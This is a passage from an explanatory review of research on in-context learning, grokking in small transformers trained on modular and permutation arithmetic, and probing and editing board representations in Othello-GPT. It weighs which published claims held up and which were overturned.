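With reversed labels, the models stayed less certain than with normal ones, and the gap stopped shrinking well before the prompt was full. Kossen and colleagues therefore rejected the Google team's statement that large models can override what they learned in pretraining. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because the Google team counted which label the model ranked first, while Kossen and colleagues measured how confident the model was in it. A model can give the reversed label most of the time and still be biased towards the usual one. The Google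 team also had access to much larger models.

The general claim that "the labels hardly matter" has been refuted. But Min and colleagues were right that examples also convey format and subject matter, which is why a prompt with wrong labels often works better than one with no examples.

### Is it gradient descent inside the network?

Gradient descent trains a network by making small weight changes that reduce its error. In 2022, several groups proposed that a transformer, the type of network behind most LLMs, can do something equivalent with the examples in its prompt without changing its own weights. The simplest demonstration is in von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*.

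Their demonstration uses attention, the operation by which a transformer moves information between tokens. For each token, the network computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. To update a token, it compares that token's query with the other tokens' keys, then adds up those tokens' values, giving more weight to tokens whose keys match better.

Now suppose that the prompt contains N pairs of numbers (xᵢ, yᵢ) that follow a hidden rule y = wx, and then a new x. Someone who wanted to find w by gradient descent would start with the average squared error:

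L(w) = (1/2N) Σ (wxᵢ − yᵢ)²

Starting from w = 0, a single step of size η gives:

w = (η/N) Σ yᵢxᵢ

The prediction for the new x is then:

wx = (η/N) Σ yᵢ(xᵢx)

One attention layer computes exactly the sum in the last line if the new x is the query, each xᵢ is a key, each yᵢ is a value and η/N is a fixed scale. It gives the same answer as one step of gradient descent, without storing w. This also works when x is a list of numbers.

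With the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), a new x of 3 and a step size of 0.4, the sum is 0.2 × (2 × 1 × 3 + 4 × 2 × 3) = 6, which is correct. If both pairs are (1, 2), the same step size gives only 2.4. One step is often not enough, but further layers can perform more steps.

The construction shows only that suitable weights exist. Von Oswald and colleagues then trained a single attention layer on a stream of random problems of this kind, each with ten pairs, and the learned weights matched the construction. Deeper networks did better than plain gradient descent by also correcting for the shape of the error curve. Akyürek and colleagues had independently designed a more elaborate version that uses several layers to carry out one step of gradient descent. Dai and colleagues applied the idea to language models and suggested that in-context learning resembles fine-tuning.

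*Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (2023) addresses a question that the toy networks leave open. Von Oswald and colleagues trained those networks only on regression problems, where learning from the pairs is the only way to reduce the error. LLMs train on ordinary text, where many other strategies also help. The construction also leaves out softmax, the step in normal attention that turns the match scores into positive weights adding up to 1.

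The formula also describes a much simpler method than gradient descent: adding up the known answers, with more weight on those whose inputs resemble the new one. Von Oswald and colleagues mention this connection themselves. If a network's predictions exactly matched those of one gradient step, both descriptions would therefore be true of it.

The order of the examples makes no difference in the formula, because a sum is the same in any order, but it does matter in real LLMs. When Kossen and colleagues gave models equal numbers of normal and reversed labels, the models' predictions leaned towards whichever kind came last. This rules out a single step over all the examples at once, but not a procedure that takes them one at a time and gives the latest ones more influence.

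*What Do Language Models Learn in Context?* (2024) reports a different test, on the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. The researchers disguised the input texts with a fixed rule that kept the task learnable from the examples, so a general learning algorithm should have been able to learn it. On three text-classification tasks, the model did worse than chance and worse than logistic regression, a standard statistical classifier. A learner that depends on how the network normally represents text might fail in this way, because the disguise would scramble those representations, but such a learner could hardly count as a general-purpose learning algorithm.

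So the claim holds for small networks trained on regression, but nobody has established it for LLMs. Von Oswald and colleagues expected their findings to explain only a limited part of a complex process.

### Do induction heads drive it?

Each layer of a transformer contains several attention units, called heads, that work in parallel. An induction head performs induction, the copying whose appearance Howe forecast. If a text mentions "Marie Curie" and later repeats "Marie", the head makes "Curie" more likely to come next. It relies on a head in an earlier layer, Howe's precursor, which marks every token with the one before it. The induction head then finds the token marked "Marie", which is "Curie", and copies it.

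In 2022, Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads account for in-context learning much more broadly. They described a looser form of copying, in which the earlier passage only has to resemble the current one. If that works for whole passages or ideas as well as for single tokens, the heads could label a film review by finding a similar review earlier in the prompt and copying its label. They also said that a model with induction heads would continue the pattern "A B … A" with B "regardless of what A and B are".

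In *Illusion or Algorithm?* (2025), Niu, Dutta and colleagues tested this on Pythia, a set of open models released with snapshots from throughout their training. They gave each model ten random tokens and an eleventh, then ten random filler tokens, then the first ten again, and the model had to supply the eleventh. The 12-billion-parameter model was right 99.9 per cent of the time and the 410-million-parameter model 99.3 per cent, but the 160-million-parameter model was right only 52 per cent of the time.

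Rarer tokens made the models less accurate. Niu and colleagues estimated how common a token is from its number in the tokenizer, which gives low numbers to the most common combinations of letters. In every model, accuracy fell as the numbers rose, with a correlation of −0.76 in the largest. The accuracy gap between common and rare tokens shrank early in training but then persisted, and it was about the same in models of every size that could do the task. They conclude that the models do not copy with a symbolic algorithm, which would treat all tokens alike.

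That conclusion may be too strong, because a model may represent rare tokens poorly after seeing few examples of them in training. Even a copying procedure that worked equally well on all clearly represented tokens would then make more mistakes on rare ones. Whatever the cause, the results contradict "regardless of what A and B are" as a description of how models behave.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), as summarised by Niu and colleagues, present a more direct challenge. They found that in-context learning is driven mainly by heads that build function vectors, which are compact internal codes for the task that the examples demonstrate. They also found that these heads develop out of induction heads during training.

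Induction heads exist and do copy, and they seem to be a step toward a more useful mechanism, but they are not the main reason a trained LLM can pick up a new task from examples. The explanations may also overlap, since von Oswald and colleagues suggest that an induction head can be seen as a special case of their gradient-descent mechanism.

### Can transformers go beyond their pretraining mixture?

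In 2023, Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni of Google trained transformers on sequences of inputs and outputs from a mixture of function families, such as linear functions and sine waves. When a prompt came from one of these families, the networks identified it and made nearly optimal predictions. They did badly on functions outside the mixture, including blends of two families in it. Some readers took this as proof that LLMs cannot generalise beyond their training data.

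The experiment cannot support that claim. Its networks were trained on only a few families of functions and no text. A network can do very well on those few families by learning each one separately, so training does little to make it learn anything more general. Web text contains so many tasks that learning each one separately would be much less efficient.

The broad reading also doesn't fit other small networks. Von Oswald and colleagues' trained layer still did as well as gradient descent when its inputs were on a different scale from those it had trained on. No model had trained on the private messages in Kossen and colleagues' test, though the models' training data did include that kind of task.

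On the other side, Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023) proved in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning* that a model pretrained on text from a mixture of hidden tasks can efficiently learn those tasks from a prompt, even when the prompt looks very unlike the training text. In their setting, in-context learning is more about identifying a task than learning it. This is largely because the set-up assumes that every test task is already in the mixture, so the model only has to find out which one it is facing.

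More recent theory treats generalisation as a matter of degree. *A Framework for Quantifying How Pre-Training and Context Benefit In-Context Learning* (2025) relates performance to prompt length and to a measure of the distance between the new task's distribution and the pretraining distribution. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) separates two errors, picking the wrong task and generalising badly within the right one, and finds that the choice of pretraining data involves a trade-off. *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting* (Tong, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) derives an upper limit on the error that depends on the quality of the examples, the model's own capability and how far the task has shifted. Such a limit guarantees good performance close to the training data, but it does not imply failure further away.

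According to *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of the field, it is still an open question how far a task can differ from the pretraining data before in-context learning fails. Yadlowsky and colleagues' result holds for the networks they trained, but the broader reading of it has been refuted.

### Memorisation or a general procedure?

*Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theories about LLMs, describes a camp of researchers who think examples in the prompt only help a model locate a task it learned in pretraining. There is evidence that memorisation also plays a part. Niu and colleagues cite Golchin and colleagues, who found that where examples improved a model's score, the score correlated strongly with how much of the dataset the model had memorised. Niu and colleagues also cite evidence that models do surprisingly well on test sets published before the models' training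 data was collected.

Memorisation cannot explain the random-token results, because nobody had written those sequences before. But harder tests by Niu and colleagues show how specialised the skill is. When they put ten tokens of filler inside the pattern, using different filler each time, the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model's score fell from 99.9 to 71 per cent.

In another test, each example was a list of four random tokens followed by the token from a fixed position in that list, and the model had to do the same with a new list. The same model was right 90 per cent of the time for the last position and 78 per cent for the first. For the second and third positions it scored 22 and 30 per cent, where choosing one of the four at random would give 25. A model with a general procedure for copying the token in position *n* would not do so well at the ends and so badly in the middle. This is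 better evidence against such a procedure than the trouble with rare tokens, since badly represented tokens would lower accuracy at every position.

Niu and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is neither memorisation nor a symbolic algorithm, and that more scale is unlikely to change this. The first conclusion fits their data well. The second is less well supported, because they had no model above 12 billion parameters, and Meta's newer Llama 3.1, with 8 billion, did better on the lists than the largest Pythia model at every position. Llama scored 40 per cent at the second position and 34 per cent at the third.

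De Wynter (2025) asked a similar question in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, using formal tasks, which have mathematically exact rules. According to a summary by the education site DAIR.AI, the study tested four LLMs on nine families of tasks, with up to 100 examples per prompt, and collected 1.89 million predictions from each model. Accuracy rose steadily with more examples, and the models became more alike.

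De Wynter argues that in-context learning meets the mathematical definition of learning. With enough examples, accuracy depended little on the model, the wording of the prompt or the distribution of the examples, which would fit a general procedure. But accuracy varied widely between formally similar tasks, and the models relied on regularities in the prompt that could cause errors when the test cases differed from the examples, especially with chain-of-thought prompts. De Wynter concludes that in-context learning has limited ability to generalise to unseen tasks.

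In Højer's terms, the models' answers change by more than a small ε when only the surface of a problem changes. Neither study shows how much of this sensitivity remains in the largest reasoning models, which can write out a procedure and follow it step by step before answering.

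## What is grokking, and which claims about it were overturned?

It is hard to tell whether an LLM remembered an answer or worked it out. Small networks trained on artificial tasks avoid this problem because researchers know every example the networks have seen. Grokking, which researchers discovered in such networks, is a jump late in training from fitting only the training examples to answering unseen ones correctly.

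### The first experiment

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small transformers to fill in missing entries in tables of arithmetic. Much of the arithmetic was modular, meaning that numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock, so 9 + 5 = 2 modulo 12. The best-known run used division modulo 97, where x/y is the number that gives x when multiplied by y. For example, 1/2 is 49, because 2 × 49 = 98, which is 1 modulo 97. The transformer had two layers and about 400,000 parameters, and it trained on a random half of the table. Each number was a separate symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 12 comes after 11.

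The network got nearly all its training equations right within 1,000 steps. On the other half of the table, which it hadn't seen, it showed almost no sign of doing better than chance until about step 100,000, and it took nearly a million steps to get almost everything right. Its loss on the unseen equations rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000 before it began to fall. Developers would usually take such a rise as a reason to stop training.

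Memorising half the table does not help with the other half, where a random guess is right about 1 per cent of the time. The late rise in accuracy therefore looked like a switch from memory to a rule. Power and colleagues also found that the output weights of some networks trained on modular addition arranged the numbers in a circle, although nobody had specified that the numbers wrap round. The 2025 paper *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* treats the method behind such circles as a sign of understanding.

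The delay depends heavily on the amount of training data. In a task about rearranging five objects, when the network trained on 25 to 30 per cent of the table, removing one percentage point of the table from the training set lengthened the median delay by 40 to 50 per cent. With much more data, accuracy on seen and unseen equations rose nearly together. For some rules, such as x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the network only memorised the training equations, even with 95 per cent of the table.

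Researchers do not dispute that grokking occurs. Many teams have reproduced it, and *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (Miller, O'Neill and Bui, 2023) reports it in simpler statistical methods, including linear regression. However, researchers have had to correct several explanations of what the networks learn and why they learn it so late.

### How a network adds modulo 113

Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked out how a one-layer transformer adds numbers modulo 113 (*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, 2023). The model had trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs and began to get the others right after about 10,000 passes through the training set.

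According to their analysis, the network places the numbers around a dial with 113 marks. Each number a becomes an angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and the whole number k sets how many marks apart neighbouring numbers sit. The network stores the cosine and sine of the angle. It then combines two numbers with the identities that students learn in trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

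sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

Finally, it scores each possible answer c as cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct. Wrapping around needs no extra step, because 100 + 50 = 150 lands on the same mark as 37.

With only one dial, some wrong answers would score almost as high as the right one. On the dial with k = 14, an answer that is 8 too high sits 8 × 14 = 112 marks from the right answer, one mark short of a full circle, so it scores 0.998. The network uses four more dials, with k = 35, 41, 42 and 52, and adds up the scores. On the dial with k = 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.99. If all five dials count equally, the wrong answer's total is about 1.4, compared with 5 for the right answer.

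A weighted sum of these five cosines explained 95 per cent of the variation in the network's 1.4 million output scores. Nanda and colleagues found that removing any one of the five frequencies from the outputs raised the loss sharply, while removing everything else lowered it by 70 per cent. This is good evidence that the network uses the structure they described, and that they were not just reading a pattern into it.

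They then examined how the structure had formed. Their measures included the loss with only the five frequencies kept and the training loss with those frequencies removed. Until about pass 1,400, the network memorised the training examples. From then until pass 9,400, the measures showed it relying more and more on the five frequencies, while the ordinary training and test losses stayed flat. The test loss dropped suddenly only between passes 9,400 and 14,000, as the network lost what it had memorised.

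So gradual progress lay behind the abrupt result. But this jump also appears in a continuous score, the test loss, unlike the jumps with model size that Schaeffer and colleagues smoothed out. The measures that showed gradual progress required knowing which five frequencies the finished network would use. Nanda and colleagues acknowledged that they had no general way to predict when the jump would come.

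### Is there one algorithm for modular addition?

The identities above require the network to multiply a quantity that depends on a by one that depends on b, which attention can do. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) fixed the attention so that every token got equal weight, and their transformers still learned to add modulo 59.

These networks apparently average the two points on the dial. On a clock face, the point halfway between 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2, as does the point halfway between 12 and 4. The point halfway between 7 and 9 lies in the direction of 8, which is opposite 2 on the same line through the centre. All three pairs add up to 4 modulo 12. Each possible sum has its own line, so the network only has to work out which line the midpoint is closest to. Zhong and colleagues named this method "Pizza", because the areas around the lines look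 like slices, and called the earlier method "Clock".

Pizza has a weakness. Numbers on opposite sides of the dial, such as 12 and 6, have their midpoint at the centre, which lies on every line. The score for an answer c therefore has an extra factor that shrinks as the two numbers move apart:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

In a network with fixed attention, the Pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variation in the outputs from a single dial, and the Clock formula about 75 per cent. The network got 33 per cent of sums right with one dial and 91 per cent with three, because pairs of numbers that are opposite on one dial are usually not opposite on another. Networks with ordinary attention depended much less on the distance between the numbers, so Zhong and colleagues concluded that these networks used Clock. When the researchers increased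 the strength of attention step by step, networks switched from Pizza to Clock.

Later work casts doubt on that division. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) downloaded one of the original Clock networks and found the filled disc of midpoints that is supposed to mark Pizza. They found the same disc in hundreds of newly trained networks, and concluded that Clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice". Their proof assumes that the input to each first-layer neuron is one wave in a plus one wave in b, an approximation that fits trained networks well. The proof also concerns an early stage of the calculation, and networks that share this stage may still differ, as the outputs of Zhong and colleagues' two example networks did.

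*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a single, more abstract method covers both. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, the only number from 0 to 14 that leaves 2 when divided by 3 and 4 when divided by 5 is 14. In the networks, each frequency picks out a set of candidate answers, and the right answer is the one that all the sets share. The sets are only approximate, because a prime modulus such as 113 can't be split into smaller factors.

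The theory predicts that the number of frequencies should grow only with the logarithm of the modulus, and McCracken and colleagues confirmed this across a wide range of moduli. Nanda and colleagues' network used five frequencies for a modulus of 113. By McCracken and colleagues' formula, six random frequencies are enough at that modulus for a 90 per cent chance that the right answer outscores every wrong one by at least a tenth of its own score.

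The dials and frequencies of the original account have held up, and *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found them again in a network that produces images of the answers. The claim that was overturned is that such networks generally use attention to multiply sines and cosines. The networks can be said to share "one algorithm" only if the term covers a family of circuits, and it is unclear whether that family includes every network. About two thirds of Zhong and colleagues' one-layer transformers, and roughly nine in ten of the deeper ones, failed their strict test for a circle, and Zhong and colleagues left those networks mostly unexplained.

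### Do networks multiply permutations with matrices?

Modular addition is an example of what mathematicians call a group, a set of operations that you can carry out in sequence and undo. Another group is the 120 ways to rearrange five objects. A network trained on this group receives two rearrangements and has to name the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing one after the other.

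Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that networks use one method for every group. Representation theory assigns each operation a matrix, a square grid of numbers, so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to doing the two operations in turn. They argued that the network looks up both matrices, multiplies them and compares the product with the matrix of every possible answer. For modular addition the matrices are rotations, so the method reduces to the dial. In their main network, patterns from two sets of matrices explained 85 per cent of the variation in the outputs, and removing the rest did not worsen performance.

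In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the set-up and could not find the matrix multiplication, apart from a trivial case in which each matrix is 1 or −1. They found that neurons sort the rearrangements into cosets, which are equal-sized classes such as "all those that move object 1 to place 5". A neuron can help rule out one class for the combined rearrangement. With five objects, 25 such checks, one for each pairing of object and place, are enough to identify the answer. Across 228 networks trained on five or six objects, more than 99 per cent of neurons showed some grouping by coset, and the grouping was usually almost perfect.

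The coset account also explains a result that the matrix account does not predict. Each neuron adds one number for the first rearrangement to one for the second, and a total of exactly zero means that the answer is in the class. The network then turns negative totals into zero, so some answers outside the class also give zero. When Stander and colleagues made negative totals positive instead, the already accurate networks became even more certain of the right answers.

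Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, then put the coset account to a harder test. If an explanation is complete, a computer should be able to use it to prove how accurate the network is without trying all 14,400 pairs. Their program builds an idealised network from the explanation and calculates how much the real one could differ from it. Using the coset explanation, the program could not guarantee an accuracy above zero for any of 100 networks.

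Wu and colleagues' explanation combines the two earlier ones. Each neuron's weights follow the pattern of a single representation and are also constant on cosets, and the neurons work together in sets. A program using this explanation guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 of the 100 networks, in about a third of the time needed to try every pair. It guaranteed nothing for about half the networks, many of which departed from the explanation. Wu and colleagues caution that a failed proof is not strong evidence against an explanation, since the program's estimate may have been too low.

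They also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network where the coset account could not apply, and the results went in the same direction. An intervention that gives the predicted result can therefore be weaker evidence for an explanation than it seems, because a different mechanism may produce the same result.

Later work overturned the claim that these networks work by multiplying representation matrices. The coset account correctly describes individual neurons but does not fully explain how they combine, and its successor covers about half the networks. The networks' ability is not in doubt, since they can multiply any pair of rearrangements. But these revisions suggest caution about neat accounts of circuits in LLMs, where researchers cannot test every input.

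### Does weight decay cause grokking?

Weight decay is a common training setting that shrinks all of a network's weights slightly at every step. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) attributed grokking mainly to the overall size of the weights, called the weight norm. A network with large weights can fit its training data in many ways, most of which fail on new data. The solutions that work on new data lie within a narrower range of smaller weights. A network that starts with large weights quickly fits the training data, and weight decay then slowly brings the weights down into that range. Liu and colleagues used this idea to produce grokking on images, language and molecules, and to remove it from arithmetic tasks.

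Nanda and colleagues' results seemed to support this. The weights shrank as the dials formed, and shrank sharply when test accuracy jumped. Their networks did not grok without weight decay or another method of restraining them. But the first published example of grokking, Power and colleagues' division run, had already shown that weight decay is not required. According to an appendix to their paper, they turned it off for that run to emphasise how late the improvement can come.

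Kumar and colleagues later found grokking in modular addition without weight decay, while the weight norm was increasing, according to *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026). *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which grokking provably occurs without weight decay.

*Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto et al., 2025) explained why many networks nevertheless fail to grok when nothing limits the size of their weights. Once a network fits its training data, it can keep reducing the loss by scaling up its outputs. Eventually the outputs are so far apart that the computer rounds the remaining error to zero, and learning stops. The networks grokked without weight decay when trained with a calculation that avoids this rounding. Limited numerical precision may therefore have caused some of the earlier failures.

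A limit on training time can also make weight decay look essential. In *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), networks were trained on addition modulo 31 with a standard method. All of them grokked with moderate weight decay, and none did without it in 15,000 passes. Those without it might still have grokked with more training, since Power and colleagues' run needed nearly a million steps.

Weight decay does have a large effect on the timing. Kim (2026), in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, derived a formula for simple linear models in which the delay is proportional to

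(1 − β)/(ηλ)

where λ is the strength of the weight decay, η is the size of each training step and β is how much of the previous step carries over into the next. Ten times the decay should mean a tenth of the delay. This roughly matches a result for a non-linear network in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026), where a tenfold increase cut the average delay from 220,000 steps to about 25,000, although there were only three runs at each setting.

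Too much weight decay prevents learning. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) describes training networks with only 12,000 parameters on addition modulo 10. Twenty per cent of runs grokked with no weight decay, 90 per cent with weight decay set to 0.1, and none at 1.0.

The claim that grokking needs weight decay or shrinking weights is false, though there is good evidence that weight decay can make it happen sooner. Researchers have not agreed on another explanation for the delay. Kumar and colleagues attribute it to a network first fitting the data with its initial features and only later learning better ones. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) describes a race between memorising and generalising, whose result depends on the size of the network and of the task. Under either explanation, the delay is separate from the ability to generalise. A network with plenty of data may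 learn a general rule without any delay, which would not be called grokking.

### Can grokking produce reasoning?

Modular addition is a poor test of reasoning because the unseen sums come from the same table as the training sums, and a network with one symbol for each number below 113 cannot take 114 as an input. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) used a harder test in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*. They trained transformers on invented facts and on questions that combined two of those facts, with no written intermediate steps.

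Suppose Ana's boss is Ben and Ben's home town is Oslo. A two-step question asks for the home town of Ana's boss. The network saw every individual fact in training, but only some of them appeared in two-step questions. Long after fitting the training data, it learned to answer new two-step questions that combined the facts it had seen in such questions. It never learned to combine facts it had seen only on their own, however long training continued.

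In a second task, the network had to compare two people's ages after seeing each age as a separate fact. It grokked this task too, and this time it also succeeded with facts that had never appeared in a training comparison.

Wang and colleagues traced the difference to where the network stores its facts. To answer the two-step question, it looks up Ana's boss in its lower layers and Ben's home town in its upper layers. But training doesn't lead it to store a fact in the upper layers unless some training question uses that fact as a second step. For a comparison, it can look up both ages at the same time in the lower layers, where it stores all the facts. When the researchers made the upper and lower layers share weights, the network did better on the harder two-step questions, which supports their explanation.

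These networks reason in the loose sense that they correctly answer problems with several steps, but only the comparison network came close to a procedure that works for any instance. "Grokked" therefore does not mean "understood", because the two-step network also made the late jump in accuracy, but its rule failed on facts of a kind it had not combined before.

It is also uncertain how much LLMs grok at all. They are trained on most of their text only once or a few times, whereas the small networks are trained on the same examples thousands of times. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) found no single moment at which a model had memorised most of its data and then suddenly improved on most tests. The model memorised different examples at different times. When the researchers paired groups of training examples with related test questions, they found delays, which they call "local grokking",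 where test scores rose after the loss on the paired training examples had levelled off. This is weaker evidence than the original effect, partly because the result depends on how the examples and questions are paired.

An earlier study of large models fine-tuned them before each test, so pretraining alone may not explain the pattern it found. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) instead looks for a delay during pretraining, using pairs of sentences in which only one is grammatical. Choosing the grammatical sentence does not require several steps of inference, so even a clear delay would leave open whether any LLM learned to reason by grokking.

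## What did the Othello experiments find inside the network?

Researchers trained the networks in the grokking experiments directly on the answers they wanted. An LLM trains only to predict the next token, so any representation of the world behind the text has to form as a by-product. Researchers looked for such a by-product in small transformers trained on records of the board game Othello. The written moves reveal little about the state of the board, but a simple program can work out the correct board for comparison.

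### Why a list of moves does not show the board

In Othello, two players, Black and White, take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board with columns A to H and rows 1 to 8. The game starts with black discs on D4 and E5 and white discs on D5 and E4. Each new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line (horizontal, vertical or diagonal) between itself and another disc of the same colour. The trapped discs then flip to the player's colour. A player who cannot trap a disc passes.

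Here is a possible opening:

| Move | What flips | Colour of D4 afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting position | Nothing | Black |
| Black plays E3 | E4 turns black, trapped between E3 and E5 | Black |
| White plays D3 | D4 turns white, trapped between D3 and D5 | White |
| Black plays C4 | D4 turns black, trapped between C4 and E4 | Black |

The record of this opening is "E3, D3, C4". D4 changes colour twice during these moves, although it does not appear in the record. It ends up black, which leaves White four legal moves: B3, B5, F3 and F5. If D4 were white, B4, F2, F4 and F6 would also be legal.

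The list of moves makes it easy to tell which squares hold a disc, because discs never leave the board. The colours are harder to work out because they depend on all the flips so far. They also depend on the rules, and *MetaOthello* (2026) uses variants of the game in which the same moves lead to different boards.

### Training on random games

In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million games. A program had generated the games by picking legal moves at random, so they contained no strategy. The network's vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc. Nothing in the input indicated that there was a board, that D3 is next to D4, or whose turn it was.

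On new games, the trained network's top-ranked move was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training. Another network, trained on about 140,000 championship games, predicted illegal moves 5 per cent of the time.

To test whether the network had memorised games, Li and colleagues trained a new network without any games that began with C5. Black has only four possible first moves, so this removed a quarter of the tree of possible games. The new network's error rate on the withheld games was still only 0.02 per cent, so it cannot have been relying on memorised games. But different games can reach the same position, and short lines of discs recur across games, so the network could still have memorised patterns smaller than a whole game.

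Checking only whether the top-ranked move is legal is a lenient test. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) measured the total probability that Othello-GPT assigned to illegal moves. Averaged over 1,000 games, this total rose during the game, reaching 7.1 per cent at move 58.

Passes are a harder test because the record does not mark them. A network that always alternated players would predict moves for the wrong player after a pass. Garg (2026) found in *How High Is 0.6?* that Othello-GPT's top-ranked move was legal in 98.67 per cent of positions after a pass, compared with 99.94 per cent overall.

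### Reading the board with probes

After each move, every layer of Othello-GPT produces a list of 512 activations. Li and colleagues trained a separate probe for each square to classify it as black, white or empty from these activations. A linear probe calculates a weighted sum of the activations for each of the three options and picks the option with the highest sum. They also tried nonlinear probes, small two-layer neural networks that could combine the activations in more complicated ways.

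These were the lowest error rates that each kind of probe achieved at any layer:

| Network | Linear probes | Nonlinear probes |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

A probe that always answered "empty" for a board square would be wrong about half the time. Probes do better even on an untrained network, because its activations still contain some information about the moves. Training the network reduced the linear probes' error only a little but the nonlinear probes' error a lot. Li and colleagues concluded that Othello-GPT represents the board, and that the representation "appears to be nonlinear in an essential way".

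### Editing the board

A probe can find information that the network never uses. In *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?* (The Gradient, 2023), Kenneth Li, first author of the 2022 paper, illustrates this problem with a story about a crow. The crow sits outside a window, hears two people call out their Othello moves, and starts calling out legal moves itself. The players then find seeds on the windowsill, arranged like the current board. To test whether the crow relies on the seeds, they rearrange them and check if its next call fits the new arrangement.

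Li and colleagues used gradient descent to adjust the network's activations, leaving its weights alone, until the probe's output for one square changed, for example from black to white. The network then completed its prediction from the altered activations. When they edited just one layer, the next layer could restore the original colour, so they repeated the edit in later layers. Editing the last five layers worked best.

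In the opening above, a successful edit of D4 from black to white should make the network predict eight moves instead of four. To score an edit, Li and colleagues took as many of the network's top-ranked moves as there were legal moves on the edited board, then counted the legal moves that were missing and the illegal ones that were included. Over 1,000 positions, the edited network averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 for the unedited network's predictions scored against the same edited boards.

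In another 1,000 cases, no legal game could have produced the edited board. The Gradient gives the example of a board with two separate blocks of discs, which is impossible because players always place new discs next to existing ones. The average error was even lower, at 0.06, compared with 2.59 without the edit.

The later layers still produced the right moves when the activations were edited to represent an unreachable board, which suggests that they work from something like the board itself. This excludes the simpler explanation that the activations store only the list of moves and an edit turns it into the list of a different game. No legal game leads to an unreachable board, so an edit could not have produced such a list.

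### Did the probe compute the board?

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist and co-author of the paper by Krakauer and colleagues, was not impressed at first. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, she points out that Othello-GPT was never trained on boards, but the probes were. If the network's activations contain only a compressed list of the moves, a powerful enough nonlinear probe could learn to unpack the list and work out which discs each move flips. The probe, not the network, would then be computing the board. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the same doubt about the 2022 probes.

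The results from the untrained network only partly answer this objection. Nonlinear probes of the same kind were wrong about a quarter of the time on that network, so they could not work out the board from just any trace of the moves. But training might have made the network store the moves in a form from which a probe could more easily work out the board, without the network ever computing the board itself.

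The edits are better evidence, because they changed what the network predicted. But Li and colleagues chose each edit by optimising against the nonlinear probe, and such a powerful search may change more than intended. Success with a probe too simple to compute the disc flips itself would be more convincing, but the simple probes had failed.

### "Mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white"

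Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the linear probes had failed because of how the discs were labelled. They used the same Othello-GPT but labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move. On Black's turn, black discs were "mine" and white discs "yours", and on White's turn the labels were reversed.

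With these labels, linear probes read the board with up to 99.6 per cent accuracy. In the same comparison, linear probes using black and white labels reached only 75 per cent, while nonlinear probes using those labels reached 98.7 per cent.

A small calculation shows why the labels matter so much. Suppose that one activation, *m*, is 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Another, *t*, is 1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's. The disc is then black whenever *m* and *t* have the same sign. A linear probe for black would need weights *a* and *b* and a constant *c* that make *am* + *bt* + *c* positive for black discs and negative for white ones:

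| *m* | *t* | Disc | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Black | *a* + *b* + *c* > 0 |
| −1 | −1 | Black | −*a* − *b* + *c* > 0 |
| 1 | −1 | White | *a* − *b* + *c* < 0 |
| −1 | 1 | White | −*a* + *b* + *c* < 0 |

Adding the two requirements for black gives *c* > 0, and adding the two for white gives *c* < 0. They cannot both be true, so no linear probe can recover the colour from these two numbers, although together they determine it. A nonlinear probe can recover it by checking whether their signs match.

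Labelling discs as "mine" and "yours" also suits the game, because the rule for a legal move is the same for both players once the colours are swapped. A network that labels discs this way needs to learn the rule only once.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg could also edit the board much more simply. Each linear probe defines a direction in the space of activations, and they pushed the activations along it:

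*x*′ = *x* + *αv*

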